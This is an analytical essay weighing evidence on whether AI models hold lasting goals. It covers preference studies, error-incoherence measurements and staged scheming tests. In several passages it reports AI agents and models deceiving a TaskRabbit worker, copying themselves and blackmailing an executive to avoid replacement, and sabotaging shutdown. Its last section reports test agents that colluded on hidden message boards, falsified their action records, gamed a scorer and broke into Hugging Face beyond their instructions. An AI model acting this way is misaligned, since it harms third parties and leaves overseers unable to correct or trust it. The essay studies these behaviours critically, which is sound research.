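Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist such changes. Larger models generally disliked gaining power by force more than smaller ones did, the opposite of what someone worried about a takeover would fear.

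The results depend partly on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. With $10,000 it always chose the money, and with $1,000 it always chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that picking A is its way of expressing indifference, because their utility functions fit better when they average over both orders. But a simple bias towards A would produce much the same choices, since it would decide the answer only when the two options were nearly equal in value to the model.

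They reworded the questions, translated them into six other languages, changed the labels and added long passages of unrelated programming work, but the preferences of the two models they tested stayed similar. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that language models' apparent cultural preferences varied a great deal with the format of the question. A forced choice can also exaggerate a slight tendency. Someone who refuses on principle to rank human lives might still show a pattern if a researcher made her choose a thousand times.

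Even stable preferences may belong to a character rather than to the underlying model. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular politicians, its preferences as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce several orderly sets of preferences, depending on the prompt. If training has made one character the default, as the persona selection model proposes, that would explain why the default answers are so consistent.

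A consistent tendency also needn't amount to a value. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave the grid-navigating model two equally short routes to its goal and placed a useless key on one of them. The model collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key. The key may again only be triggering a habit.

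Preference studies are therefore a reasonable way to find possible lasting aims. To test one, researchers would have to give a model chances to pursue it across unrelated tasks, and check whether the model does so even when that means doing worse at the assigned task.

### Whether failures are consistent

If a capable model had the wrong goal, we would expect many of its mistakes to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

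error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error.

In one experiment, models had to repair software, and automatic tests checked each repair. Suppose a model passes a given test with probability p, and scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Its average score is p, so its squared bias is (1 − p)², its variance is p(1 − p), and its total error, the sum of the two, is 1 − p.

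| Chance of passing | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the chance of passing. Over many tests, it is in effect the chance that a model that has just failed a test would pass it on another attempt.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. When the researchers divided attempts at the same question by length, the longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the pattern.

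The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

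Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results suggest that many failures can be explained without a hidden goal. But their measure compares the results of separate attempts, and doesn't show whether the steps within one attempt serve a single end. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers in 10% of its attempts, always to get the same information. If these attempts were scored like the software tests, 90% of the agent's error would count as incoherence, even though each break-in was purposeful. This limits what we can infer from the result about takeover, which might take only one successful attempt.

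The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the training objectives behind them were seriously wrong. They worry that where developers do train for the wrong objective, the resulting consistent errors would come to outweigh other errors as models improve.

Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, without affecting bias. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo an action and average over several attempts, but they expect other forms of error correction to help. If so, the agents that companies find most useful may be those that are best at keeping to a course of action, whether or not it is a good one.

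### Staged tests and their retellings

Some of the best-known evidence comes from scenarios that researchers designed to reveal bad behaviour, and these can become more alarming as people retell them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told a story about GPT-4, which couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. In his version, GPT-4 went to the website TaskRabbit to hire a person to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment.

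An article in Nautilus compares this with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone on TaskRabbit. They gave it a false name and a credit card, dealt with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it what to do when it lost track. Harari's version closely follows the one OpenAI published, which didn't mention these prompts and interventions.

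The Nautilus article explains the lie as statistically likely text, since the internet contains many complaints about captchas from people with poor eyesight. That may be how GPT-4 produced it. But a false excuse was also useful for the task, and the published prompt didn't supply one. The episode is weak evidence that a model may deceive someone to complete an assigned task. It is not evidence that the model wants anything once the task is over.

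Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks, told an audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The Nautilus article traces the story to a test by Apollo Research. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. They also gave it an email saying that the company no longer shared this goal and was therefore replacing it. Hinton said he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, and he defended his conclusion by appealing to instrumental convergence.

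The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't behave as that argument assumes. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first accumulate resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. This is true, but people care about many things besides coffee, and Apollo told the chatbot to care about only one thing. The test therefore resembles the coffee robot example. It shows that a model may resist replacement when someone gives it a goal and tells it to ignore everything else, but not that the model wanted to survive before it read the instructions. The result still matters because a user might give a model similar instructions.

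In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models in fictional companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

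In some versions, some models blackmailed the executive even though their replacement would have had the same goal. The coffee robot would have no reason to stop another robot from delivering the same coffee, so pursuing the assigned task doesn't explain the blackmail well. The models may have had some aim of staying in operation. They may also have been continuing a familiar story, in which a machine learns that someone plans to switch it off and happens to discover that person's secret.

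Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which its written reasoning said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This is some evidence that it wasn't merely playing along with an obvious fiction. However, the researchers didn't control what it believed in each run, and whatever made it suspect a test may also have made it behave more cautiously.

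Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. Models had to solve a series of short maths problems, and partway through they received a notice that their computer would shut down before they could finish. When instructed to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs, and the company's codex-mini model did so in 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro never sabotaged the shutdown when given that instruction, but without it Claude did so in 3 runs and Gemini in 9.

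Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't do both. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. A clearer instruction probably wouldn't have ended the resistance completely if the models had strongly wanted to survive.

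Palisade later reported that o3 and Grok 4 sometimes resisted shutdown even with clearer instructions, and that models were more likely to resist when told that they would never run again. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their most general instructions. We wouldn't expect that from either a survival drive or ambiguous instructions alone. Most of the evidence still suggests that models give too much weight to a task. A system that does this can be hard to switch off, but developers have a better chance of correcting it than if it wanted to survive for its own sake.

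*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan, some people took this as a new compound word, but she might have been signing about the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to teach language to a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied recordings and found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to the teachers' prompts.

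Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI research, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also object to mentalistic descriptions that go beyond the evidence. They ask for experiments that could distinguish scheming from something simpler, but don't conclude that AI systems can't scheme.

In the blackmail scenario, for example, researchers could make the person having the affair an employee with no influence over whether the model is replaced. A model that was trying to prevent its replacement would have no reason to blackmail that employee, while one that was following the cues of a thriller might do it anyway. Replacing "the model wanted to survive" with "the model produced text that threatened an executive" would be less useful than this test, because the second description doesn't predict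 whom the model would threaten next.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The test was not designed to see whether the agents would attack a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what they did, mainly between 7 and 13 July. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

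OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to obtain a piece of secret data from a target program using one specified weakness, and the instructions ruled out other approaches. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means that many agents had tasks they couldn't complete within the rules.

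OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret data for any of the tasks. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because they had read about the benchmark and believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the data. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the data.

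The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. Some learned to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information there about the scoring system. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

METR had AI classifiers label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, with more than one reason allowed per agent. The classifiers labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring system, 89 in solutions or other agents' work, 66 in useful access or credentials more widely, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They also found that many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something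 useful.

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few changed their plans for ethical reasons. One agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to some data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

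Levine says that another AI agent, not a human, gave the agents the goal of hacking Hugging Face. That is partly right, since one agent suggested looking for access and others later coordinated the attack. But the classifiers found that only 25 of the 100 agents joined because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have had a reason that came from their own task. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader of the post suggested more simply that the system may have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may just have been useful ways to do that.

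We can check whether we need to mention a goal by comparing this with a rule that doesn't mention one, such as "join in with whatever other agents on the message board are doing".

| What the agents did | Does "get a pass from the scorer" predict it? | Does "join in with the others" predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| They kept working after they could produce the secret data | Yes, given their mistaken belief about the scorer | No, since it doesn't explain what the work was for |
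| Over 90% of those already established on the board joined the attack | Only loosely, since many didn't know how it would help | Yes |
| Some risked their own task to gather information for others | Only if they thought they had little to lose | Yes, if others asked them to |
| One cancelled an experiment because it might spoil its own task | Yes | No |
| One vetoed the email to a researcher | No | No |

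The goal better explains the direction of the agents' work. Someone who knew on 9 July that the agents were trying to get past the scorer couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but could have predicted that they would look for information about the scorer wherever they thought it might be. A list of rules could match this only by including a separate rule for each of their projects. The rule about joining in better explains how quickly the attack grew. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate, which might have produced such a habit.

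The agents that took risks for others are harder to interpret. Many believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing, or had little time left. This fits an agent that cares first about its own result and second about its peers. But other agents had deliberately recruited those with little to lose, so the pattern may reflect the recruiters' choices. We could explain every row of the table by saying that the agents wanted to pass, wanted to help one another, and disliked some forms of manipulation. But past events are easy to explain if we can keep adding aims, so this explanation needs a new test.

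One test would be to run the agents again after telling them truthfully that nobody would check how they had obtained the data. Most should submit the data and stop if their goal was to pass, but many should carry on if they had learned a habit of exploring and joining in. METR couldn't run this test on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

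The investigation has other limitations that Summerfield and colleagues would recognise. METR studied agents that had used the message board, so it can't say how they differed from the many thousands that hadn't. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although that model had also taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that its descriptions often took the agents' point of view. The agents' written reasoning may also have left out some of what influenced them. Their actions are firmer evidence, because a large number of agents kept changing their methods over several days while working towards much the same result.

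This is the best evidence so far that AI agents can pursue a task well beyond its limits. Some of the harm was accidental. On 4 July, before the main incident, agents' heavy use of one of OpenAI's internal systems caused an outage, which led to a security investigation and a pause in some of the tests. Nothing suggests that any agent intended the outage, which made it harder for the agents to continue. But they did work towards breaking into Hugging Face, even if they did it for a test score.

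This behaviour also gives some support to instrumental convergence. Agents working on different exercises sought the same things, including information, access and help from others. The support is limited because all of them were ultimately working towards a pass from the same scorer. It would be stronger if agents with unrelated aims had done the same.

There is less evidence of a lasting aim. The work continued after individual agents had finished, because they left notes for one another. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another agent that had the same exercise and more time. An aim can last this way even if each agent has it only while working on its task. But the shared project was still about passing the exercises, and most of the activity stopped when a large group of agents shut down on 12 July, apparently because of something outside their control.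 METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances.

Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, and investigators have reported similar boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. This suggests that the agents tend to use the same means across different tasks. To find out whether they also have a lasting aim, researchers would have to look at what agents use the boards for when their tasks have nothing in common.
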